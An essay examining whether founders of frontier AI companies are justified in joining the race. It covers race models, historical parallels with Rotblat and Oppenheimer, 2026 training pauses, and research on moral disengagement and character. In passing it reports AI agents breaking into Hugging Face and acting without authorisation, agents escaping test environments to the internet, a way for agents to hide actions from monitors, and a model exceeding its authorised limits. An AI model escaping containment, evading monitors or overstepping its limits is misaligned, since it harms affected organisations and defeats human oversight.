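Suppose a careless company will lead the AI race if a careful one stays out, and the risk of catastrophe will then be 20%. If the careful company joins, it has an even chance of leading, which would lower the risk to 10%. The overall risk would then be 15%, the average of the two, so joining reduces it by 5 percentage points.

Now suppose the company's arrival also makes everyone hurry, which adds 6 percentage points to the risk whoever leads. The two figures become 16% and 26%, and the overall risk is 21%. The world is slightly more dangerous than if the company had never existed, even though the company is twice as careful as its rival. The two risks would be equal if hurrying added 5 points.

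In general, the break-even equals the company's chance of leading multiplied by the amount it would lower the risk if it led. The careless company's risk is 20% throughout the table.

| Chance that the careful company leads | Risk if it leads | Break-even for extra risk from hurrying |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 5 points |
| 25% | 10% | 2.5 points |
| 50% | 16% | 2 points |
| 50% | 20% | 0 points |

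The last row describes founders who are wrong about being more careful. For them, any hurrying at all makes joining a mistake.

All of this assumes that somebody was certain to build the technology without the careful company. If there was a one in four chance that nobody would have, the risk without that company was only three quarters of 20%, or 15%. Joining would then not reduce the risk, even if nobody hurried.

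Joining can also lower the overall risk. Suppose the company's arrival adds 6 points by hurrying the other developers, but its research and example make every developer safer by 4 points. The net increase is 2 points, which brings the overall risk to 17%, still below 20%. These figures are invented and ignore the benefits of AI, and nobody knows the real ones. But anyone who relies on the replaceability argument needs at least a rough estimate of how much their company hurries the others, and Altman didn't mention the question in his email.

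### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how another competitor affects a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum called µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

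A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues work out the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. In the simplest version of their model, no team knows its own capability or any other team's.

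- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning, compared with letting a rival win, is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so it gains ε*se*/µ.
- With *n* equal teams, it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway. In that case it now runs an extra risk of ε for nothing, which costs it ε/*n*.

Teams keep cutting safety until a further cut would lose them as much as it gains, which happens when the safety level *s* = µ/(*en*). The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least as large as *en*.

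If µ and the enmity *e* are both 1, the risk is 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 80% with five. Extra teams raise the risk because each team becomes less likely to win and so has less to lose from its own recklessness, while the advantage of skimping on safety stays the same. Halving *e* to 0.5 reduces the risk to zero with two teams, 33% with three and 60% with five.

George would have filled an existing vacancy, so the number of weapons chemists would have been the same whatever he decided, while people who start an AI company add a team. The model gives them reason to expect that this will make every team less careful, including their own. It can't show whether joining is a mistake overall, because all its teams have the same values and face the same temptations, so it can't represent a company that is by nature more careful than the others.

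In one version of the model, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', and adding teams can even lower the risk. Only weak teams are tempted to cut safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. If capability matters much more than risk-taking (µ = 5, *e* = 0.5), going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. In a closer race (µ = 1), the same change raises it from 56% to 72%. The leading AI companies keep overtaking one another, which looks more like the closer race.

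The model's enmity term measures how much a team would hate to see a rival succeed, not how likely it thinks the rival is to have an accident. An American company that fears what the Chinese government would do with a working superintelligence has high enmity, and in the model high enmity leads a team to take fewer safety precautions. So a leader who keeps telling employees how terrible it would be if the other side won may be making the company less careful.

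Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity between teams and encouraging them to merge. OpenAI's promise to help a careful rival would do both if the company acted on it.

### Testing the premises

The claim that somebody would build this technology anyway was less certain in 2015 than it is in 2026. Several well-funded American companies and strong Chinese ones are now developing it, and closing any one of them wouldn't end the race. But this is partly because founders acted on the belief that the race was inevitable. Glover called this kind of process a spiral, in which the number of people doing something leads more people to do it, as in a run on a currency. The argument also ignores timing. If a company brings a dangerous system forward by two years, safety researchers and legislators lose two years of preparation, even if someone else would have built it eventually.

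The supposedly worse builder also changes. It was Google in Altman's email, presumably OpenAI for the people who left to start Anthropic, and now it is often China. Olson reports that four leading American companies endorsed a possible pause in September 2026, and that few people expect China to join a voluntary one. The companies' endorsement makes sense only if they believe they can affect how soon the technology arrives.

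Nearly every founder claims to be more careful. Musk helped found OpenAI partly because he distrusted Google, and later started xAI partly because he distrusted OpenAI. These founders could all be more careful than the least careful developer, but that developer wouldn't necessarily be the one to take their place. If Anthropic had never existed, much of its staff might have worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, whose leaders also talk about extinction. The true comparison may be closer to 16% against 20% than to 10% against 20%.

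Founders are also poor judges of the question because they have so much to gain from one answer. In September 2026, investors expected Anthropic to try to raise $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion. Gavin Baker, a technology investor whom Olson quotes, thought Amodei was surely sincere in the regulatory proposals he made that month, but also that they would be good for Anthropic's business in the long run. Amodei can be sincere and still be wrong about his own company. A founder who started out careful may also not stay that way. OpenAI also began as the safer alternative, and in July 2026 it lost control of its own agents.

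The claim that joining doesn't make the race worse is the weakest of the three. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within weeks Google's management had declared a "code red", the New York Times reported. So a company founded to be a safer alternative to Google made Google hurry. Anthropic saw this danger. According to its *Core Views*, it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and released it only when the gap with other public models had narrowed. So a company can join without immediately speeding up the others, but Anthropic's restraint lasted only until competitors had narrowed the gap.

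A founder might reply that one more company speeds up AI development by too little to matter. In an example from Glover, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit steals one villager's lunch. The next week they feel guilty, so each takes a single bean from every villager's bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit says he has harmed nobody, because no villager can notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers still go hungry. If each new company shortens the time left for safety work by a few days, those days add up in the same way.

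The best argument for joining is probably influence. The four companies endorsed a possible pause the same weekend that Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to pace itself, and he would have received much less attention as the head of a think tank. But David Sacks, a White House adviser, and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley argue that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead. Because a leading company could benefit in this way, people have more reason to suspect its motives than an outsider's.

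A company's influence can also weaken the law. According to Wiblin, the draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated would have stopped states from requiring companies to publish safety plans, undergo independent evaluations or report incidents, which would have undone most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. He also points out that even if Anthropic's own systems were perfectly safe, someone would still need the power to stop more reckless companies, and the bill would have made that harder. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's reason for existing, which is that other developers are more reckless. When Wiblin wrote, Anthropic was offering to let states set standards for evaluators and require off switches, but apparently not to let them halt training.

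### Rotblat and the people who stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had one of the strongest versions of the replaceability argument. He joined the Manhattan Project, the American and British effort to build an atomic bomb, because he thought someone far worse might build one first. Germany had invaded Poland, where his wife and family still were, and he believed the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using his, according to Digital Commonwealth's summary of an interview with him.

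In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalls a "disagreeable shock" in March 1944, when General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said at dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat already doubted that his work was justified, but he stayed because he couldn't rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut. Towards the end of 1944, he learned that they had given up long before. In an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he said he decided that his presence was "no longer justified", and he resigned and went back to England.

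Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the bomb project on moral grounds, according to *Retrospective*, Holdren's obituary of him in *Science*. In *Leaving the bomb project*, Rotblat (1985) recalled why the others stayed. Many were curious whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and planned to worry about controlling it afterwards. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers.

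Rotblat's leaving didn't stop the bomb. The United States tested one the following July and destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. It didn't influence his colleagues either, because American officials told him not to discuss his reasons. They also suspected him of spying. *Rotblat* (2009), a page on the history of the Pugwash movement, describes a thick dossier of supposed evidence against him and says his belongings disappeared on the train home. Glover thought a principled refusal could improve the moral climate among scientists, but it can only do so if other people know about it.

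The people who stayed hoping to influence how the bomb was used had no more success. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and about 70 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition urging President Truman not to use the bomb against Japan without first offering terms of surrender, but the petition made no difference.

Rotblat became influential later, when he helped to found the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. He shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the organisation. Having left probably made people more willing to listen to him, but it wasn't essential, since Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos until the war ended, also became a prominent campaigner for arms control.

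Rotblat's departure did not change what happened to the bomb, so judged by that alone, he could have stayed. Glover would add that we can admire someone's character without agreeing with what he did. But Rotblat treated "someone worse will build it" as a claim that could turn out to be false, kept checking it, and left when it proved false. AI leaders who rely on the same claim should be able to say what would make them stop. OpenAI's 2018 charter came close to this, although OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival met the conditions for stopping.

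An AI leader who stopped could also achieve more than Rotblat did. Rotblat was one physicist among thousands, and the project went on without him. A chief executive who persuaded the board to close a frontier developer would remove a competitor from the race, at least if its staff and computers didn't go to the others. No general could forbid the chief executive from explaining the decision, either. Even Jacob Coxon, a researcher without the power to close the company, was able to say publicly why he was leaving Anthropic.

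## How leaders carry the burden in practice

No head of a frontier developer has closed the company over the danger of AI, but several say the position weighs on them. Leaders can say this without giving anything up, so it is less informative than what they gave up because of the danger, whether anyone outside the company could confirm it, and how long the sacrifice lasted.

### What the leaders say

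Altman has talked about the burden more than the others. In September 2025 he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he had not slept well since ChatGPT launched. According to Quartz's *Sam Altman hasn't had 'a good night of sleep' since ChatGPT launched*, he worried about small decisions on how ChatGPT behaves, which add up across hundreds of millions of users, rather than about rogue machines. "The person I think you should hold accountable for those calls is me," he said.

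A year later, Fortune asked Sam Altman about the strain of the job in an interview and took its headline from his remark "You get used to anything". In November he told the podcaster Raj Shamani that he tolerates chaos well and that nobody could build superintelligence and have a quiet life, according to Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026). He also said he misses sitting in a coffee shop on a Saturday afternoon, which he could still do, but with two security guards at the next tables, according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman tells Raj Shamani he misses anonymous coffee shop visits*.

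These losses may be painful, but they come with fame, and they make nobody safer. Getting used to pressure can help a leader think clearly in an emergency, but getting used to danger is worse, because people who have run a risk many times without an accident tend to stop noticing it. Altman's remark was about strain, so it isn't evidence that he has stopped noticing the risk.

Amodei treats whether to work on AI as a question he has already answered. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, mentions the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". Part of his answer is that the builders of AI can change the odds through their choices, unlike someone rolling dice. If he is right, he bears more responsibility, because a disaster at Anthropic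 would be partly the result of choices that he and his colleagues made, not just bad luck.

Hassabis has said less about himself. In 2025 he told the Guardian that he would have preferred to keep AI in the laboratory for longer and do more scientific work like AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. At the time he was running a laboratory competing to release chatbots.

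In October 2026 Altman said on a Politico podcast that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in exchange for AI's benefits, but should refuse catastrophic risk. *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he was explaining how OpenAI's view of regulation differs from Anthropic's. Some trade of this kind is unavoidable, since the only sure way to prevent every AI scam is to stop people from using AI. Altman wanted people to accept bounded risks "that we understand", but the break-in at Hugging Face doesn't fit that description, because by his own account it surprised him.

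### What stopped in 2026, and when it started again

That summer and autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work, mostly reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and learns whatever earns a high score.

| Company and occasion | What it stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July break-in | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | After two weeks |
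| OpenAI, same period | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | 28 August |
| Anthropic, after incidents in outside tests | Higher-risk reinforcement learning, and outside tests of hacking ability | Mostly by 31 August, after several weeks |
| OpenAI, after a model reached the internet in September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 1 October, after 11 days |

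OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to research. It didn't put a price on them, but it estimated that monitoring takes computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. Monitoring continues to require this computing power after a pause ends.

The pause may also have helped OpenAI keep its researchers. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought more of them would have left without it, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI had recently lost its head of safety systems and its head of ethics. Freedman still considered the pause a legitimate effort, and a company can do the right thing partly because its staff would leave otherwise.

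OpenAI slowed its work on Astra from 7 August because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI's own safety framework required the slowdown. The company was keeping a promise it had made in 2023, and Astra was on sale within a month.

Outsiders could check very little of this. OpenAI announced its two-week pause on 18 August, after it had ended. Four days earlier, Anthropic had said that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. On 31 August, it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped some training for several weeks. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic had paused only the riskier training environments, but readers of the first would not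 have expected the second. Nolan (2026), in Fortune, described Anthropic's pause as one in training unreleased models, which makes it sound broader than it was.

Anthropic took its most expensive measures before the summer. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month, after finding that it was producing them faster than it could check them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. Because the incidents had not yet come to light, the company was not responding to bad publicity, so these measures are better evidence of sincere concern than anything it did in August. They did not prevent the incidents, though, and Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe.

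OpenAI's September pause led to concrete repairs. The company had teams of agents attack its own research systems, and the agents escaped from their test environments and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI says it fixed what they found before it restarted training, but it did not announce the restart until 23 October, three weeks later. On 22 October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had described further weaknesses they had found in a trial review earlier in the year, including a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

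OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total, which was long enough to repair known faults. Amodei thinks that "even an extra year or two" would allow enough alignment research to greatly reduce the danger, but the pauses were far too short for that research.

Shelving a new model probably cost OpenAI more. In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Earlier that month, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had called the previous version its most aligned model to date, so a newer model can be less aligned than the one before it. Outsiders could not run the tests, but they could at least see that GPT-6.1 Astra did not go on sale.

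The gap was short. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which beat the original Astra on one broad test at less than a third of the cost, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). It was the company's first public model with a "high" rating for self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI. The rating measures what a model can do, so we can't infer from it whether OpenAI fixed the fault that had stopped GPT-6.1.

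### The essay and the requests for regulation

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He had become convinced that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI was starting to help build its own successors and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what misaligned systems might do. According to The Indian Express's summary, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thought a worse attack within a year could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

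Amodei proposed three steps that stopped short of halting training. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators (outside assessors with access close to that of employees). Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on how fast they develop AI. Finally, governments would seek a deal that included China. Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

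The essay drew criticism from several sides. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto Romero, reports that President Trump refused a slowdown and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Romero also found that some readers took the essay for marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, while others thought it didn't go nearly far enough. Quartz had similarly said that a warning Amodei published in January read partly as "a positioning statement". Even if these warnings were good marketing, they could still be true, and Amodei could still have meant them.

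It is harder to tell whether Anthropic then slowed down. It was still releasing new models, since by November OpenAI was comparing its own with Claude Fable 5.2, but Amodei had never promised to stop. To measure a slowdown, we would need to know when the company would otherwise have released each model, and only Anthropic knows that. A model released in November might have been ready in September, or it might have been finished late. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei conceding a related problem with the company's long safety reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

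In the sequel, Amodei claims that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. The delay to the first Claude in 2022 is one example. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. He adds that it sometimes had no real choice, and that a company deserves little credit in those cases.

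Leaders have also asked governments to regulate them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, Amodei proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. The new regulator could require tests and audits, and block or reverse the release of a dangerous model. In August OpenAI backed a California law, passed the year before, that makes developers publish safety frameworks and report losses of control. OpenAI also asked the state to cover monitoring during development. Brockman signed a White House agreement in September, but its standards are voluntary.

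A request for regulation places no burden on a company until it becomes law, so the details of what the company supports matter more than the request. OpenAI gave up little by backing a law that already applied to it, though its proposal on monitoring could be expensive. Anthropic's record is mixed. The regulator Amodei proposed could block a release, but under the draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated, the government would have had to seek a temporary court order. In November Amodei said he opposed any broad ban on state AI laws, which partly answers the criticism of that draft.

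### Two readings of a leader who warns and keeps building

These leaders may be honest people in a race that none of them can end alone. If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI would continue, and vice versa, so each asks for a rule that would slow everyone. Or asking for such a rule may be a convenient way to pass the decision to somebody else. The leader gets credit for the warning, keeps the revenue, and can blame the government if nothing changes.

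A small game theory example shows why these are so hard to tell apart. Suppose two companies must each decide whether to slow down. The numbers show how much each kind of leader likes the result, from 0 (worst) to 4 (best).

| | Rival slows down | Rival keeps racing |
|---|---|---|
| Honest leader slows down | 3 | 0 |
| Honest leader keeps racing | 2 | 1 |
| Opportunist slows down | 3 | 0 |
| Opportunist keeps racing | 4 | 1 |

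The honest leader and the opportunist differ only in how they rank racing ahead while the rival slows down. The honest leader ranks it below slowing down together, because it is more dangerous, and the opportunist ranks it first.

Let *p* be the probability that the rival slows down. Slowing down is then worth 3*p* on average to either leader. Racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, to the honest leader, who should therefore slow down only if *p* is above one half. For the opportunist, racing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, which is always more than the 3*p* from slowing down.

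If both leaders think the rival has a 30% chance of slowing down, both will race, and both can truthfully say they would prefer everyone to slow down together. Their behaviour differs only when each can be confident about what the other will do. This makes verification a good test of sincerity, because a leader who secretly wanted to race while others slowed down would have reason to avoid evaluators. Amodei and Altman both agreed to admit them, which counts in their favour.

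Distrust keeps *p* low. Altman told Shamani that when the stakes are this high, many people come to trust only themselves to build the technology. He named nobody, though Shamani had just listed Amodei, Musk and two other former colleagues who started rival companies. The description also fits Altman, who in 2015 wanted someone other than Google to build it first.

The example leaves out an important option that real companies have, which is to slow down a little on their own. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some training for weeks and remained among the leading AI companies, though a year's delay might still be ruinous. Both readings can also be true of the same person, who may sincerely want a rule and still be relieved when it doesn't come.

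### What psychologists know about people in this position

Psychologists have studied how decent people come to do things they would normally condemn. Nobody has measured this in AI company executives, so the research can suggest what to look for but can't be used to diagnose anyone.

People usually feel bad when they break their own standards. The psychologist Albert Bandura called the process of switching that feeling off moral disengagement, and he described eight ways people do it. They can tell themselves that the harm serves a good cause, give it a milder name, compare it with something worse, say that somebody else decided, or spread the responsibility across a group. They can also play down the consequences, blame the victims, or think of them as less than human.

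In a 1975 experiment, Bandura, Underwood and Fromson asked students to punish groups of people for poor decisions by giving them what the students believed were electric shocks. Some students thought they alone set the strength of a shock, and others thought it depended on a group. Some also overheard the people receiving the shocks described as decent, some overheard them described as animals, and others heard no description. Students gave stronger shocks when they shared responsibility, and the dehumanising remarks had an even larger effect.

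Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo (2005) tested the idea in prisons in three southern American states. Staff who carried out executions were more likely than other guards to justify the death penalty and to deny personal responsibility for it. Staff who comforted the prisoners and their families mostly rejected such justifications. But the study compared staff at only one point in time, so it can't show whether carrying out executions changed their attitudes or whether people who already held those attitudes volunteered.

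The link between moral disengagement and behaviour is modest. Gini, Pozzoli and Hymel (2014) combined 27 samples with 17,776 children and teenagers and found a correlation of 0.28 between moral disengagement and aggression, so differences in disengagement account for about 8% of the differences in aggression. Among adults, Moore and colleagues (2012) found that employees who scored higher on a short moral disengagement questionnaire behaved worse at work, according to their supervisors and co-workers.

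Examples from Bandura's list are easy to find in what AI leaders say. Leaders who say "someone worse would build it" are comparing the harm with something worse, and "pacing" is a mild name for slowing down. But a justification can make someone feel better and still be true. Schindler could have truthfully said that a worse man would otherwise run his factories. The list helps us identify which arguments a leader has a motive to believe too easily, but we still have to check whether they are true.

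Moral licensing is the idea that people who have just done something good feel free to behave worse. Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin (2009) asked students to write a story about themselves using flattering, neutral or unflattering words, and then invited them to give to charity. Students who used flattering words gave $1.07 on average, those who used neutral words gave $2.71, and those who used unflattering words gave $5.30. If this applied to AI leaders, publishing a warning about AI risk might make it easier for them to approve a risky training run afterwards.

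However, the study had only 46 participants, and Blanken and colleagues did not find the effect in three larger replications. Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015) then pooled 91 studies of licensing with 7,397 participants and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. This means that a random person who had just done something good would behave worse than a random person who hadn't about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

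Even that estimate is probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. Kuper and Bott (2019) corrected for this with two methods. One reduced the effect to 0.18, or about 55 times out of 100, and the other to −0.05, effectively zero. So licensing is a poor reason to distrust a leader who issues warnings.

Ethical fading is a subtler process. Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick (2004) proposed that people often do wrong without feeling any conflict because they have stopped seeing the decision as an ethical one and see it as a matter of engineering or business. Euphemisms contribute to this, as does a series of small steps, each barely different from the last. The paper is theoretical and has no effect size of its own, but it builds on experiments they published in 1999.

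In those experiments, participants imagined running a factory in an industry that had agreed to clean up its smoke. Some heard that inspectors might catch them if they broke the agreement, but that the chance was low and the fine small. They kept to the agreement less than participants who faced no inspections, apparently because the small fine made them treat pollution as a business expense. If leaders who ask for regulation get a law with trivial penalties, it could make their companies less careful than no law would, though laboratory experiments with imaginary factories are weak evidence for that.

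### Whether regret changes anything

Bernard Williams, who invented George the chemist, also described a feeling he called agent-regret. In his example, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. A bystander would be horrified, but the driver feels something different because he was the one who did it. People would tell him, rightly, that it wasn't his fault, but they would think less of him if he agreed at once and drove on. Williams thought someone who feels agent-regret typically wants to make amends, even though he owes nobody an apology.

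Altman may have felt something like this about suicide. In the Carlson interview he estimated that about 1,500 people a week might talk to ChatGPT and then kill themselves. The figure is a guess, based on the assumption that a tenth of the people who die by suicide use ChatGPT. Hindustan Times' *I haven't had a good night's sleep since ChatGPT launched* quotes him as saying, "Maybe we could have said something better." Some of those people would have died whatever ChatGPT had told them, but a caring person in his position would still wonder whether it could have said something better.

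But Williams's driver was blameless. If he had skipped servicing his brakes, he should feel guilty, and it would be a mistake to treat the death as a tragedy that merely happened to him. Parents had already sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their teenage son to kill himself. Altman called the case a tragedy, which is accurate but doesn't settle whether his company was at fault.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI reviewed what its agents had done earlier and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. This gave each organisation a chance to repair the damage, and may have given it a reason to sue. OpenAI's response is better evidence that it took the matter seriously than Altman's statements about how he felt, because amends are easier to observe than feelings.

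J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, is the best-known example of a scientist who felt responsible for a weapon. In October 1945 he told President Truman that he felt he had blood on his hands. Truman was disgusted and later said he never wanted to see Oppenheimer again. In 1947 Oppenheimer told an audience that physicists had "known sin".

Oppenheimer acted on his concern. In 1946 he was the main scientific author of a plan to put uranium mines and the most dangerous nuclear plants under an international authority. The United States presented a revised version to the United Nations, and the Soviet Union rejected it. In October 1949 he chaired the committee of scientists that advised the government against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, which could be a thousand times more powerful than the atomic bomb. He signed a statement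 warning that it might become "a weapon of genocide". Three months later, Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

But Oppenheimer never turned against nuclear weapons in general. The same committee favoured making more atomic bombs, and in 1951 he helped promote smaller ones for use on European battlefields. That year Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design for the hydrogen bomb, and Oppenheimer stopped opposing it. He explained in 1954 that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only afterwards. He presumably felt much the same about Hiroshima in 1951 as he had in 1949, so those feelings can't explain why his advice changed.

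Opposing the hydrogen bomb did not require remorse either. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, who sat on the same committee as Oppenheimer and were not known for public guilt, signed a separate statement condemning the bomb in even stronger terms. So Oppenheimer's remorse probably gave him a reason to work on arms control, but it was a poor guide to which weapons he would support.

Oppenheimer opposed the hydrogen bomb, but he could only recommend that Truman stop its development. In 1954 the government revoked his security clearance, partly because of that opposition, and he never advised it on weapons again. Altman and Amodei can stop a training run themselves, so they can act on any concerns they have without first persuading a president.

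## What integrity is, and the dispute over Sam Altman's candour

A chief executive may have promised to stop a dangerous project, but nobody else can be sure that he will if stopping would cost billions of dollars. People hope that he has integrity, which means keeping one's stated commitments, and telling the truth about them, when one stands to lose by it. The potential loss is essential to the definition because anyone can keep a promise when they have nothing to lose.

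### What integrity is not

A leader can be sincere and wrong. Suppose a chief executive misreads test results and announces, in good faith, that her monitoring software will catch any AI agent that escapes. She lacks competence, but she hasn't lied or broken a promise, so her integrity isn't in doubt. Someone with higher principles who read the results just as carelessly would have made the same announcement.

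Sincerity doesn't guarantee integrity. Suppose a company leader promises on Monday to delay a release and means it, but by Friday has honestly persuaded herself that the delay is unnecessary. She has been sincere all week but hasn't held to her commitment.

Suppose a founder decided at twenty that machines ought to replace humanity, and has since turned down several fortunes rather than compromise. He is consistent, and Bernard Williams's account suggests that he has integrity too. Williams thought of integrity as being true to the commitments that make someone the person he is, which is why he objected to telling George the chemist to drop his commitments whenever a utilitarian calculation went against them. In a later essay he added that, unlike generosity, integrity isn't a motive. People with integrity have the strength of character to act from the motives that are most deeply their own,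 and those motives could be terrible.

Cheshire Calhoun argued in "Standing for Something" (1995) that accounts like this leave out other people. Nobody knows for certain what is worth doing, so we have to work it out together, and each of us owes the others our honest best judgement. Someone who hides her opinions to please an audience, or drops them for a reward, fails the people who needed to hear them. Calhoun's account also counts against fanatics, because standing for something in front of others requires taking their objections seriously, which fanatics don't do.

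A leader can change his mind without losing his integrity. If he called for strict regulation in 2023 and opposes it in 2026, he may have learned something. People can judge his reasons if he admits that his view has changed and explains why, but not if he tells each audience what it wants to hear.

Kindness is no substitute for integrity. A manager who can't bear to disappoint either of two deputies might promise each of them the job of running the research department. He wishes them both well, but both will plan their lives around a promise he can keep to only one of them. A tobacco executive, on the other hand, could have integrity and still do harm, if he said openly that cigarettes kill people, promised his shareholders to sell as many as possible, and kept that promise. The public needs more than integrity from the leader of an AI company, but without it they can't rely on anything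 he says about safety.

### Whether people have stable characters at all

Judging a leader's integrity is useful only if people behave in roughly the same way across situations, and some famous experiments suggest they don't.

Stanley Milgram (1963) recruited 40 men from around New Haven, Connecticut, for what he called a study of memory. An experimenter told each man to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, and the shocks were to rise in steps from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake, and the victim was an accomplice who pounded on the wall at 300 volts and soon afterwards stopped answering. Twenty-six of the 40 men continued to 450 volts. Yale students whom Milgram had asked beforehand expected about one person in a hundred to go that far. In a later version, two accomplices posed as fellow participants and refused to go on, and only 4 of 40 men continued to 450 volts.

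John Darley and Daniel Batson (1973) sent 40 students at a Princeton seminary to another building to give a short talk. On the way, each passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who believed they were late. Some were about to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, but this made no statistically significant difference.

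Both experiments are a little weaker than their reputations suggest. Darley and Batson had only 8 students in the unhurried group and 10 in the hurried one, so the percentages who helped represent 5 people and 1 person. Gina Perry, who studied Milgram's archives, found that many of his participants doubted the shocks were real, and that those who believed in them were more likely to stop. But when Jerry Burger repeated a shortened version of Milgram's experiment in 2009, 70% of his participants were willing to go past 150 volts, by which point the victim was demanding to be let out.

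The philosopher Gilbert Harman concluded in 1999 that there may be no such thing as character. John Doris took a more moderate view in *Lack of Character* (2002), arguing that people have narrow traits, so someone might be honest with money but dishonest in examinations. This fits an older study by Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May (1928), who gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. Children's honesty in one kind of test correlated only weakly with their honesty in another, at about 0.23.

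Defenders of character can answer that virtue is supposed to be rare, and that 14 of Milgram's 40 men did refuse to finish. The psychologist Seymour Epstein (1979) replied on statistical grounds that a single act reveals little about a person, just as one exam answer reveals little about a student, but many acts together reveal a lot. If behaviour on any two occasions has a correlation of *r*, a person's average over *k* occasions and their average over another *k* have a correlation of *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

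The middle column of the table applies this formula to Hartshorne and May's 0.23. The last column shows how well the same record predicts a single new act, measured by the correlation *r*√*k*/√(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), which cannot exceed √*r*.

| Occasions already observed | Correlation with the average of as many new occasions | Correlation with one new occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 9 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
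| 20 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.48 |

Epstein was right that character predicts behaviour over the long run. Someone who has watched a colleague for years can predict fairly well how honest he will be over the next few. But a correlation of 0.48 accounts for only 23% of the differences between people. Even a perfect record therefore leaves most of the variation in any single act unexplained.

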